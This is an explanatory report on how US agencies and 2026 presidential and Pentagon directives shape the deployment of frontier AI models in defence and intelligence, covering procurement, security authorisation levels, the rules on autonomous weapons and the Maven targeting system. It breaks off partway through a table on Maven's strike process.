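# How government priorities shape the early deployment of advanced AI in defence and intelligence

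## Which agencies decide, and by what means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. DeCesare (2026), in *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*, lists the abilities people usually have in mind: sophisticated reasoning, writing software, handling text, images and other media, and carrying out tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models and sell access to consumers, businesses and governments.

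Governments seldom own advanced AI models, but they are large customers, control the networks used for classified work, and can restrict exports. Officials therefore have some say in whether intelligence analysts, power companies or the general public get a new model first. Most of the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 are American.

### Why governments buy the models

American policy favours buying AI over building it. In June 2026 President Trump directed the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). These agencies are the Pentagon (which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. They may customise or build their own AI where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

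The main reason for buying models rather than training them is speed. Trump told the agencies to revise their purchasing to close the gap between the models the public can use and those the government uses. To train its own frontier model, a government would first have to assemble the chips, data and researchers that the companies already have, and the best models would improve in the meantime. This argument seems reasonable, but the memorandum contains no estimate of the cost of either option.

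Buying AI makes an agency dependent on its supplier and vulnerable to whatever happens to that supplier. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in 2026 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. The Pentagon is responding to this dependence by signing up several suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes a television interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

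### Who decides in the United States

No single agency is in charge. Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, mapped the responsibilities in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026) and warned that they were likely to change. Two presidential directives date from the same month, NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which covers early government access to models. Together, the map and the directives give roughly the following division of powers.

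| Body | Role | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Sets the department's technical direction as its chief technology officer | Can keep a supplier out of the department-wide agreements the office negotiates |
| Chief Digital and AI Office (Pentagon) | Leads the department's adoption of AI and runs shared AI services | Can leave a model off those services |
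| Defense Information Systems Agency, DISA (Pentagon) | Checks the security of cloud services that hold Pentagon data | Can refuse or revoke approval, up to the Secret level |
| NSA and its AI Security Center | The director decides which models count as covered frontier models; the centre helps companies protect their models | None over public release; can influence security rules for classified networks |
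| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies' AI purchasing and testing; leads the study of foreign AI | Can order an end to contracts on intelligence systems if a company repeatedly departs from presidential policy |
| CIA | Buys and uses AI for its own work | Its own systems only |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Runs export controls on goods and technology with civilian and military uses | Can require a licence, and refuse it |
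| National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (Commerce) | Tests models under voluntary agreements, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps run the early-access scheme | None |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA | Defends civilian federal networks; helps operators of critical infrastructure obtain tools | Can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies |
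| Energy | Oversees the national laboratories and their supercomputers | Its own systems only |
| Office of Management and Budget | Writes AI rules for agencies; helps plan computing capacity | Indirect, through those rules |
| White House security, science and cyber offices | Draft and coordinate presidential directives; review agencies' plans | Indirect, through the president |

Critical infrastructure here means services whose failure would endanger a country, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and telecoms.

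Within the Pentagon, authority has moved towards Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Chief Digital and AI Office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, when the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under Michael. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the office's predecessor, thought it would signal to the forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters said it would connect research more closely with use in the field. Companies now deal with a shorter chain of command, because Michael is the department's only chief technology officer and oversees six innovation organisations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reported.

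The NSA's position is more awkward because it is both a customer and an assessor. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to all the models on the market, and its director decides which of them pass the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409. Horizon noted that OpenAI and others argued for a civilian agency to do the evaluating. The obvious candidate is NIST's centre, which expanded its testing agreements with AI companies in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The centre's standing then became doubtful because of reports that it had been told to stop publishing its results. A June 2026 letter about these reports from the Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter* (2026), shows that a senator took them seriously but does not confirm them.

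Formal assignments are a poor guide to which agencies will matter next. Treasury had very little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026. Neither June directive gives the Bureau of Industry and Security any task, yet within weeks Commerce had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular model. CISA, by contrast, received several central tasks even though it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

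### Six means of influence

The first means is a presidential directive ordering agencies to adopt AI faster, share it or test it. Such directives bind agencies but not companies, and neither June directive gives anyone a right to enforce it in court. Both also depend on money that Congress has already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Treasury had made no specific budget request for its new clearinghouse.

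Agencies also influence deployment through what they buy. A large order gives a company a reason to adapt its model to government networks, work it might otherwise postpone. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Such an announcement is weak evidence that anyone is using the models. Breaking Defense found that some of the companies were still settling details, and that the Pentagon had not said when the models would be available or at what price.

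Staff cannot use a product their agency has bought until it has a security authorisation, the formal approval to run on a government network of a given sensitivity. This is the least visible of the six means, and it can delay a model's use even when every senior official wants the model.

Companies restrict how agencies may use their models, either through contract terms or by training the model to refuse certain requests. An agency may instead ask for an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the model for any legal purpose regardless of the company's own restrictions. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency can choose another supplier. It can also impose a supply chain exclusion, a formal decision that bars the product from the agency's systems and from its contractors' work for it. Exclusion is worse for the company than losing the contract because it can also drive away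 private customers. The Pentagon imposed one on Anthropic in 2026, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of it.

Early access means that an agency receives a model before its general release. Under Executive Order 14409, this applies to covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may also work with the government to choose trusted partners, organisations that receive a model before others or while others cannot have it. Access can take very different forms. As Defense One explained, the NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy inside a government system, or receive it only for security tests. A company can switch off its own service, but it would find it much harder to take back a copy on government machines.

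The last means is export licensing. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or release it to a foreign person. The item can be a chip or a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Technology can be legally exported without leaving the country, as when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its California office. This is called a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which means the company now needs a licence for a named item. Officials can do this quickly because they don't have to write a general rule first, but the public may learn little about their reasons. Remote access is the use of a model or chip over a network without receiving the weights or hardware. Export rules were developed for shipments and transfers of know-how, and it is often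 unclear how they apply to a customer abroad who queries a model running in Virginia.

### Network levels and what they require

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information they hold. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because DISA merged them into neighbouring levels. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sets rules for suppliers, and its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets rules for the offices that buy cloud services. Both build on FedRAMP, the programme that the whole federal government uses to assess cloud services.

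| Level | Information | Main demands on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified data | FedRAMP approval at the moderate level or higher; the service may run over the internet and share its cloud with the public |
| 4 | Unclassified information that law or policy protects | FedRAMP approval plus Pentagon controls; a Pentagon sponsor; administrators who are US persons |
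| 5 | More sensitive protected information, and unclassified national security systems | As at Level 4, with the high FedRAMP standard and stricter controls |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A federal contract; separate infrastructure that connects only to Secret networks |
| "7" | The most highly classified systems | Other rules, outside DISA's two guides |

Breaking Defense calls Level 7 "a semi-official term". For work above Secret, DISA refers Pentagon offices to cloud services that the intelligence agencies offer.

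The largest practical step is from Level 5 to Level 6, where a supplier can no longer serve the government from its ordinary data centres. It needs dedicated machines in buildings approved for classified work, a requirement that STIG Viewer's *V-259887* (2024) reproduces. An AI company therefore has to install and maintain a second copy of its model, cut off from the systems its engineers use every day.

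DISA has since tightened the rules on staff. According to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), the June 2026 release treats everyone at the supplier with access to the system as an administrator and requires each of them to have a government background investigation at Levels 4, 5 and 6. At Level 6 they must also be US citizens, and the company must hold a facility clearance or show that it is in the process of getting one. InfusionPoints is a consultancy with an interest in making the rules sound demanding, but its main complaint is fair. Government offices handle the investigations and clearances, so a supplier can do everything required of it and still have to wait.

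Approval comes in two stages. DISA first grants a provisional authorisation, which covers one service and not the whole company. An official in the office that wants the service then weighs the remaining risk and grants an authority to operate. A model that runs on another company's approved cloud inherits much of that cloud's compliance, though it still needs its own approval. This favours the big cloud companies. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already share a Pentagon contract covering everything from unclassified to top-secret work. The checks cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, but not whether a model's answers are correct.

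### One model's path to a classified screen

Suppose an American company has just trained a model, Heron, and an analyst at a US military command wants to use it on the Secret network.

The company can first ask whether Heron is a covered frontier model. If the NSA's director decides it is, the company may give the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This could save time later, since government specialists would already know the model. The NSA, Treasury and CISA cannot use this process to stop Heron, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The company may also decline to take part, a gap that the Congressional Research Service raised with Congress.

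Commerce can stop it through an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The company would then need a licence before foreign persons, possibly including its own employees, could use Heron. A company that cannot quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones might have to suspend the model for everybody, including the analyst.

Next, the Chief Digital and AI Office could buy access to Heron for the whole department, or the command could order it through a cloud company. The under secretary can speed up the purchase by adding Heron's developer to an existing group of suppliers. But if the developer forbids some military use and the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use", the talks can fail and leave the analyst without the model, however good it is.

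Once a contract is in place, a Pentagon office must sponsor Heron for Level 6. The company installs its separate copy, and an accredited outside assessor tests the service and reports to DISA, which grants or withholds the provisional authorisation. This stage would be considerably shorter if the company started from a cloud that already has Level 6 approval, and longer if cleared engineers were in short supply.

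The command's own authorising official makes the final decision before use, and may refuse even after DISA has approved. If DISA and the Pentagon's chief information officer designate Heron as a service for the whole department, a single authority to operate can cover every office. After analysts start using Heron, DISA can still revoke its approval, a step it calls "an extreme measure", and the Pentagon can end the contract. Updates also have to pass through change controls, so the classified copy may fall behind the public version.

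For a CIA analyst on a top-secret network, the CIA's own officials would make the decisions, under policies that the Director of National Intelligence helps to set. DISA's guides do not apply on such a network. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory would depend on the Energy Department, whose laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

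## The 2026 directives on AI in national security agencies

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to adopt frontier models faster. In June President Trump gave a similar order to all the national security agencies. Officials need to know what to prioritise when speed conflicts with testing, security checks or a supplier's conditions. Hegseth plainly put speed first, while Trump's order was less clear about which should take priority.

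### The Pentagon's January strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth dated 9 January. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted it as the third such strategy in four years. The memorandum was one of three issued that day, on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to go first. Several involve AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

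| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation of combat against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence becomes weapons "in hours not years" |
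| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence moves from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Commercial AI models for three million staff, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A standard method for building agents that do office work |

Hegseth promised "single accountable leaders" for the projects, each working with a sponsoring organisation, but the strategy does not name the leaders or the sponsors. The projects report monthly to Feinberg, the deputy secretary, and Michael, the under secretary. Their first demonstrations to users were due within six months, by 9 July. The Chief Digital and AI Office supplies the data, models and computing. Every service, command and agency also had to nominate at least three projects for a second tier, which the office ranks by speed and impact. A classified annex contains further initiatives,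 so the public list of priorities is incomplete.

Hegseth's most concrete order was for the Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, which he made a primary criterion for future purchases. This is very ambitious for the Secret network, which needs separate copies of the models and layers of approval. To address this, Hegseth told offices to accept one another's security authorisations more readily. Michael was also to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 30-day target probably favours companies that already run a classified service, since they only have to update it.

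Hegseth was open about the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources, and future funding for AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Because usage is much easier to measure than help to the mission, offices may push staff to use a tool to protect its budget.

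In the strategy, Hegseth also ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and models whose developers restrict lawful military uses. Officials had until 8 July to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, a demand that led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" in these terms, replacing what the strategy calls "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon already had guidelines under that name. In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which found that Pentagon projects did not always follow them closely. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The finding suggests that written safeguards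 were a weak constraint on projects under pressure to deliver, though it does not show that the January strategy caused the lapses.

### What Trump ordered in June

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June. Its four pillars, as named in the White House text, are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adaptation pillar is a preference for commercial and open-source AI.

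The adoption pillar requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Trump set no number of days, so Hegseth's 30-day target remains the only measurable version of this order, and it binds only the Pentagon. The assurance pillar requires rigorous testing and security measures for the same models, but the memorandum has no rule for what officials should do when testing would delay access.

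The assurance pillar also contains the provision that could change the companies' business most. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model in its own data centre, but the company would still have the "capability" to do so. A strict reading of the rule would therefore push agencies towards running copies on machines that the government controls. Under a looser reading, a promise in the contract would be enough, and the reference to "contractual clauses" supports that reading.

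The rule is hard to reconcile with rapid updates. Every new version of a model is a material change, so officials would have to keep approving new versions to meet the 30-day target. The rule also does not cover interruptions caused by the government itself, so a clause binding Anthropic would not necessarily have prevented the NSA's temporary loss of Mythos 5.

To enforce these policies, Trump ordered the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can do so for default, meaning the company broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no breach. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year where national security requires it, for example for urgent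 operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

How widely the clause applies depends largely on what counts as a pattern, but the memorandum gives no number of incidents. It also sets out no procedure for the company to answer and no rule on whether a waiver can be renewed. Most of the policies are instructions to agencies, which a company could hardly violate. A company could most easily breach the bans on disabling or altering a system and on ideological bias. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, summarised the clause as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. That is a plausible account of the motive, but the clause does not mention usage restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and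 Streamline Procurement* (2026), another law firm's alert, predicted that agencies would turn the four pillars into contract requirements, which would presumably settle these questions.

The accountability pillar bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance ban adds little, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. An agency can continue a programme that its lawyers consider legal, and the ban does not address whether AI makes lawful surveillance more intrusive by letting analysts search far more material.

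### Deadlines

Trump attached dates to eleven tasks.

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Pentagon |
| 3 September | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Office of Management and Budget |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not stated |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | White House science adviser; Office of Management and Budget |
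| 3 October | Revise purchasing to bring in the best models from several suppliers | Pentagon; Director of National Intelligence; agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with companies to protect their AI | Pentagon; Energy; Director of National Intelligence; NSA |
| 3 October | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Same four |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
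| 3 October | Develop and introduce an AI curriculum for staff | Director of National Intelligence; Pentagon |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Pentagon; NSA |
| 3 October | Submit standard testing methods for review | Pentagon, through the NSA; Director of National Intelligence |

The Pentagon appears to have missed the best-known deadline, which was for updating Directive 3000.09. By early December, three months after the due date, no update seems to have been published or reported in the news, though one could exist as an internal document.

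It is unclear whether the agencies met the other ten deadlines. Several of the products are internal papers and one is classified, so the lack of a public announcement would be weak evidence that a deadline was missed. Some tasks are also easy to declare finished. The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts" towards its reserve, and the testing methods only had to be sent to two White House offices for review.

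Agencies were to provide frontier models immediately, but even a draft of the common methods for testing them was not due for four months. In the meantime, an agency could use its own tests, but the results would be hard to compare with another agency's.

The partnerships with companies, by contrast, are meant to keep foreign governments from stealing or copying American models. One method of copying is distillation, in which a developer queries a model many times and trains another to imitate the answers. The White House accused China in April of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Companies that join can receive threat intelligence and help with vetting staff, and can take part in joint security exercises.

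### The rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person controlling them. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It assigns named senior officials to oversee how such weapons are developed, bought, tested and used. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it reviews particular weapons under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

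The senator was Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine. In a letter to Hegseth of 12 June, Gallego (2026) wrote that the current directive requires a weapon to work as intended, operate within geographical limits, allow people to stop it, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate it. He worried that rewriting the directive in 90 days would weaken these requirements. An enemy might then trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians, and the host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces in response. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. When NOTUS contacted him the following week for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he had received no reply.

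In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the January strategy "apparently" removed the requirement for operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The strategy's text does not support so strong a claim, because it mentions neither the requirement nor the directive. In June, Trump treated the directive as still in force. A narrower concern is that the Barrier Removal Board could arguably waive parts of the directive, which is a Pentagon policy and not a statute, because Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. There is no public evidence that the board has done so.

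The Pentagon's reassurance was also inaccurate. An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement, a standard that a commander can meet by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets.

There was a reasonable case for an update. Michael Horowitz, who formerly directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, had expected one anyway because the technology had changed so much. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for tightening the definitions, since people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes a broader change that would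 treat the whole chain of software that leads from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

For frontier models, the CSIS proposal matters more than the rules on drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or recommend a target to an officer. Gallego also asked about such recommendations. An update that did not cover them would leave the most common military uses of frontier models outside the directive.

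Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive, which CSIS identified as its first fixed revision cycle. The reviews could keep the rules current or give officials a regular opportunity to loosen them. Congress may limit how far officials can change the rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and NOTUS described a defence bill that would put parts of the directive into law, which would prevent Pentagon officials from waiving or rewriting those parts on their own.

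### What Trump replaced

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, together with its "associated guidance". The Biden memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, had similar aims: American leadership in AI, its use for national security, and its safety and trustworthiness. The differences are mainly in the framework that accompanied it, which set detailed conditions on use. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, describes that framework in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the old testing arrangements in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations.

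| Subject | Memorandum 25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list of prohibited uses | Bans on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risky uses | High-impact uses identified for extra scrutiny | No such category; a governance policy to follow within 90 days |
| Minimum safeguards | Risk-management practices that agencies had to follow | General standards of reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability; detailed practices to follow |
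| Rights | Human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and privacy | Constitutional protections, and the civil liberties and privacy of "American citizens" |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through the civilian standards institute NIST | Methods from the Pentagon, NSA and Director of National Intelligence |
| Other countries | Pressure for shared international norms | A strategy for engaging allies on threats from foreign AI |
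| Suppliers | Not the source of the present termination rule | No power to disable systems; contracts end after repeated misconduct |

EPIC is right that Trump removed guardrails when he signed NSPM-11. The list of prohibited uses and the minimum practices lost their basis, and the memorandum contains no equivalent. But EPIC did not mention that Trump had also ordered a new governance policy, due by 3 September and consistent where appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. If that policy restored most of the old safeguards, the loss would have been temporary. Until its contents are public, EPIC has the stronger argument.

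EPIC also correctly objected that the phrase "American citizens" leaves out the many noncitizens in the United States who have constitutional and privacy protections. But a presidential memorandum cannot reduce constitutional rights, and the same sentence of NSPM-11 requires agencies to comply with the Constitution. The practical risk is that an agency writes its internal rules with only citizens in mind.

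Horowitz saw "more continuity than change". This is convincing on accountability, since both presidents kept commanders responsible for the AI they use, but less convincing on the detailed safeguards. Horowitz was more concerned about implementation. A system that relies on people in the chain of command works only if they respect Congress and the courts, and Horowitz doubted that this White House would be trusted to do so.

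Nguyen called the memorandum "neither deregulation nor acceleration" but an attempt to manage dependence on companies that the government cannot replace. The termination and no-disable clauses fit the point about dependence well, but the rest of the description is hard to reconcile with Trump's order that agencies "accelerate" adoption. Nguyen also said the memorandum provides for independent evaluation, but its testing provisions rely on agencies that will use the models themselves. Nguyen was more persuasive in pointing out that, although the government will control a deployed system, the memorandum does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are acceptable.

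In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) found a "more cautious, custodial stance" in NSPM-11 and the executive order on AI security from the same week. Klare pointed to the testing requirements, the surveillance ban and the power to end contracts. The testing requirements support this reading, particularly given that a January strategy listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers". But the power to end contracts protects the government from its suppliers, and could make it harder for a supplier to insist on caution.

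Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first, which is the description closest to the directives' text. Trump remained cautious about faulty models, foreign theft and unreliable companies, but postponed most of the detailed rules on how agencies themselves may use AI.

### Money and the Autonomous Warfare Command

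Neither Hegseth nor Trump attached a sum to any project or task, so the public documents do not show how much funding each priority has. Hegseth named three funding sources: existing AI programmes, the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a reserve that the Pentagon withholds from other budgets. The strategy promises "substantial resources" for computing but gives no figure.

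NSPM-11 contains a general condition about appropriations, which Trump repeated for only two items, the plan for computing facilities, with its test range, and the development of ways to keep AI reliable and controllable. The repetition has little legal effect, but both items are expensive and largely concern whether the models work safely, while revising the purchasing rules takes mostly staff time. If money is short, agencies could easily adopt AI faster than they can check that it works safely.

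Drones and other unmanned weapons are a clearer priority in the Pentagon's reorganisation. A Defense Autonomous Warfare Group existed by June. In July Hegseth created the post of manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the top of the department, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. An Autonomous Warfare Command was announced on 30 September, and Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each armed service is to set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

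A four-star officer would lead the Autonomous Warfare Command and bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the planning team, Project Agincourt, which reports directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's 30 November schedule and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress on new powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

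This is good evidence that Hegseth gives autonomous weapons high priority, but it shows much less about frontier models. The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, and a cheap drone can follow a target using software far simpler than a frontier model. The timing is more informative, because the Pentagon has been designing a headquarters for autonomous warfare and preparing to ask Congress for new powers while the update of its rules for autonomous weapons is apparently overdue.

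Congress has some leverage because creating a new combatant command requires legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which might allow much of the work to begin anyway.

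## The Maven system for intelligence analysis and targeting

The Autonomous Warfare Command exists mainly on paper, but American forces already use AI to find targets and plan strikes. Their main tool for this is the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir. It shows intelligence from many sources on one map and lets officers order a strike from the same screen.

### Why targeting came first

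The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Satellite images posed the same problem. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told the think tank that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery.

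Analysts also lost time gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said they had spent 97 percent of their time collecting information and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are surely rough, but Cameron Stanley, the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, similarly described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The work suited the AI of the time because computer-vision models could already recognise vehicles, an analyst could check a label by looking at the picture, and commanders could easily see the time saved. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took its place.

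### Who owns Maven and who pays for it

"Maven" refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, which displays their results alongside other intelligence. Under the Biden administration, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the imagery work and the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text-based functions. CSIS dates this split to 2022, while Palantir dates the move to the NGA to 2023.

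On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take over all oversight of the platform within 30 days. He also decided to make it a programme of record, meaning a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that he promised "stable funding and resourcing" in a memo, and that every combatant command already used the platform. The Pentagon then asked Congress for $2.3 billion for 2027 to cover the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related programme for managing battles.

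Feinberg justified the decision by saying the platform was important to a larger project to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services and of allies. That project is going less well than Maven. The Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the project and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the deal as a sole-source award, although the same entry describes it as "full & open". The deal initially covered five combatant commands, including those for the Middle East, Europe and the Pacific (DefenseScoop, 2025). In September 2024 a separate $99.8 million contract opened the platform to all the armed services (GovConWire, *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for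 Maven Smart System Expansion*, 2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon added $795 million to the first deal without extending it beyond May 2029 (Maher, *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, 2025).

The new ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion is the most the Pentagon may spend under the contract, so it is evidence of expected demand rather than use. The Army told DefenseScoop it had raised the ceiling "in anticipation of future demand". NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article presents a $10 billion Army agreement from July 2025 as part of Maven's growth, which is misleading because that agreement combined 75 existing Palantir contracts.

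The number of users is less certain. CSIS put it at more than 20,000 in May 2025 and estimated about 80,000 a year later by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The figures for 2024 also conflict. Tom's Hardware reports that the 20,000 was four times the March 2024 total, which implies about 5,000 users then. But Palantir's chief technology officer told a House committee during 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a news story on LexisNexis.

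### From sensor to strike

CSIS pieced together how the platform works from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A strike on a newly detected target would go roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Takes in drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents | Direct the sensors and choose which areas to watch |
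| Object detection | Marks possible targets in the images with a yellow box | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Merging of sources | Puts the detections on one map with friendly forces and civilian populations | Compare the sources |
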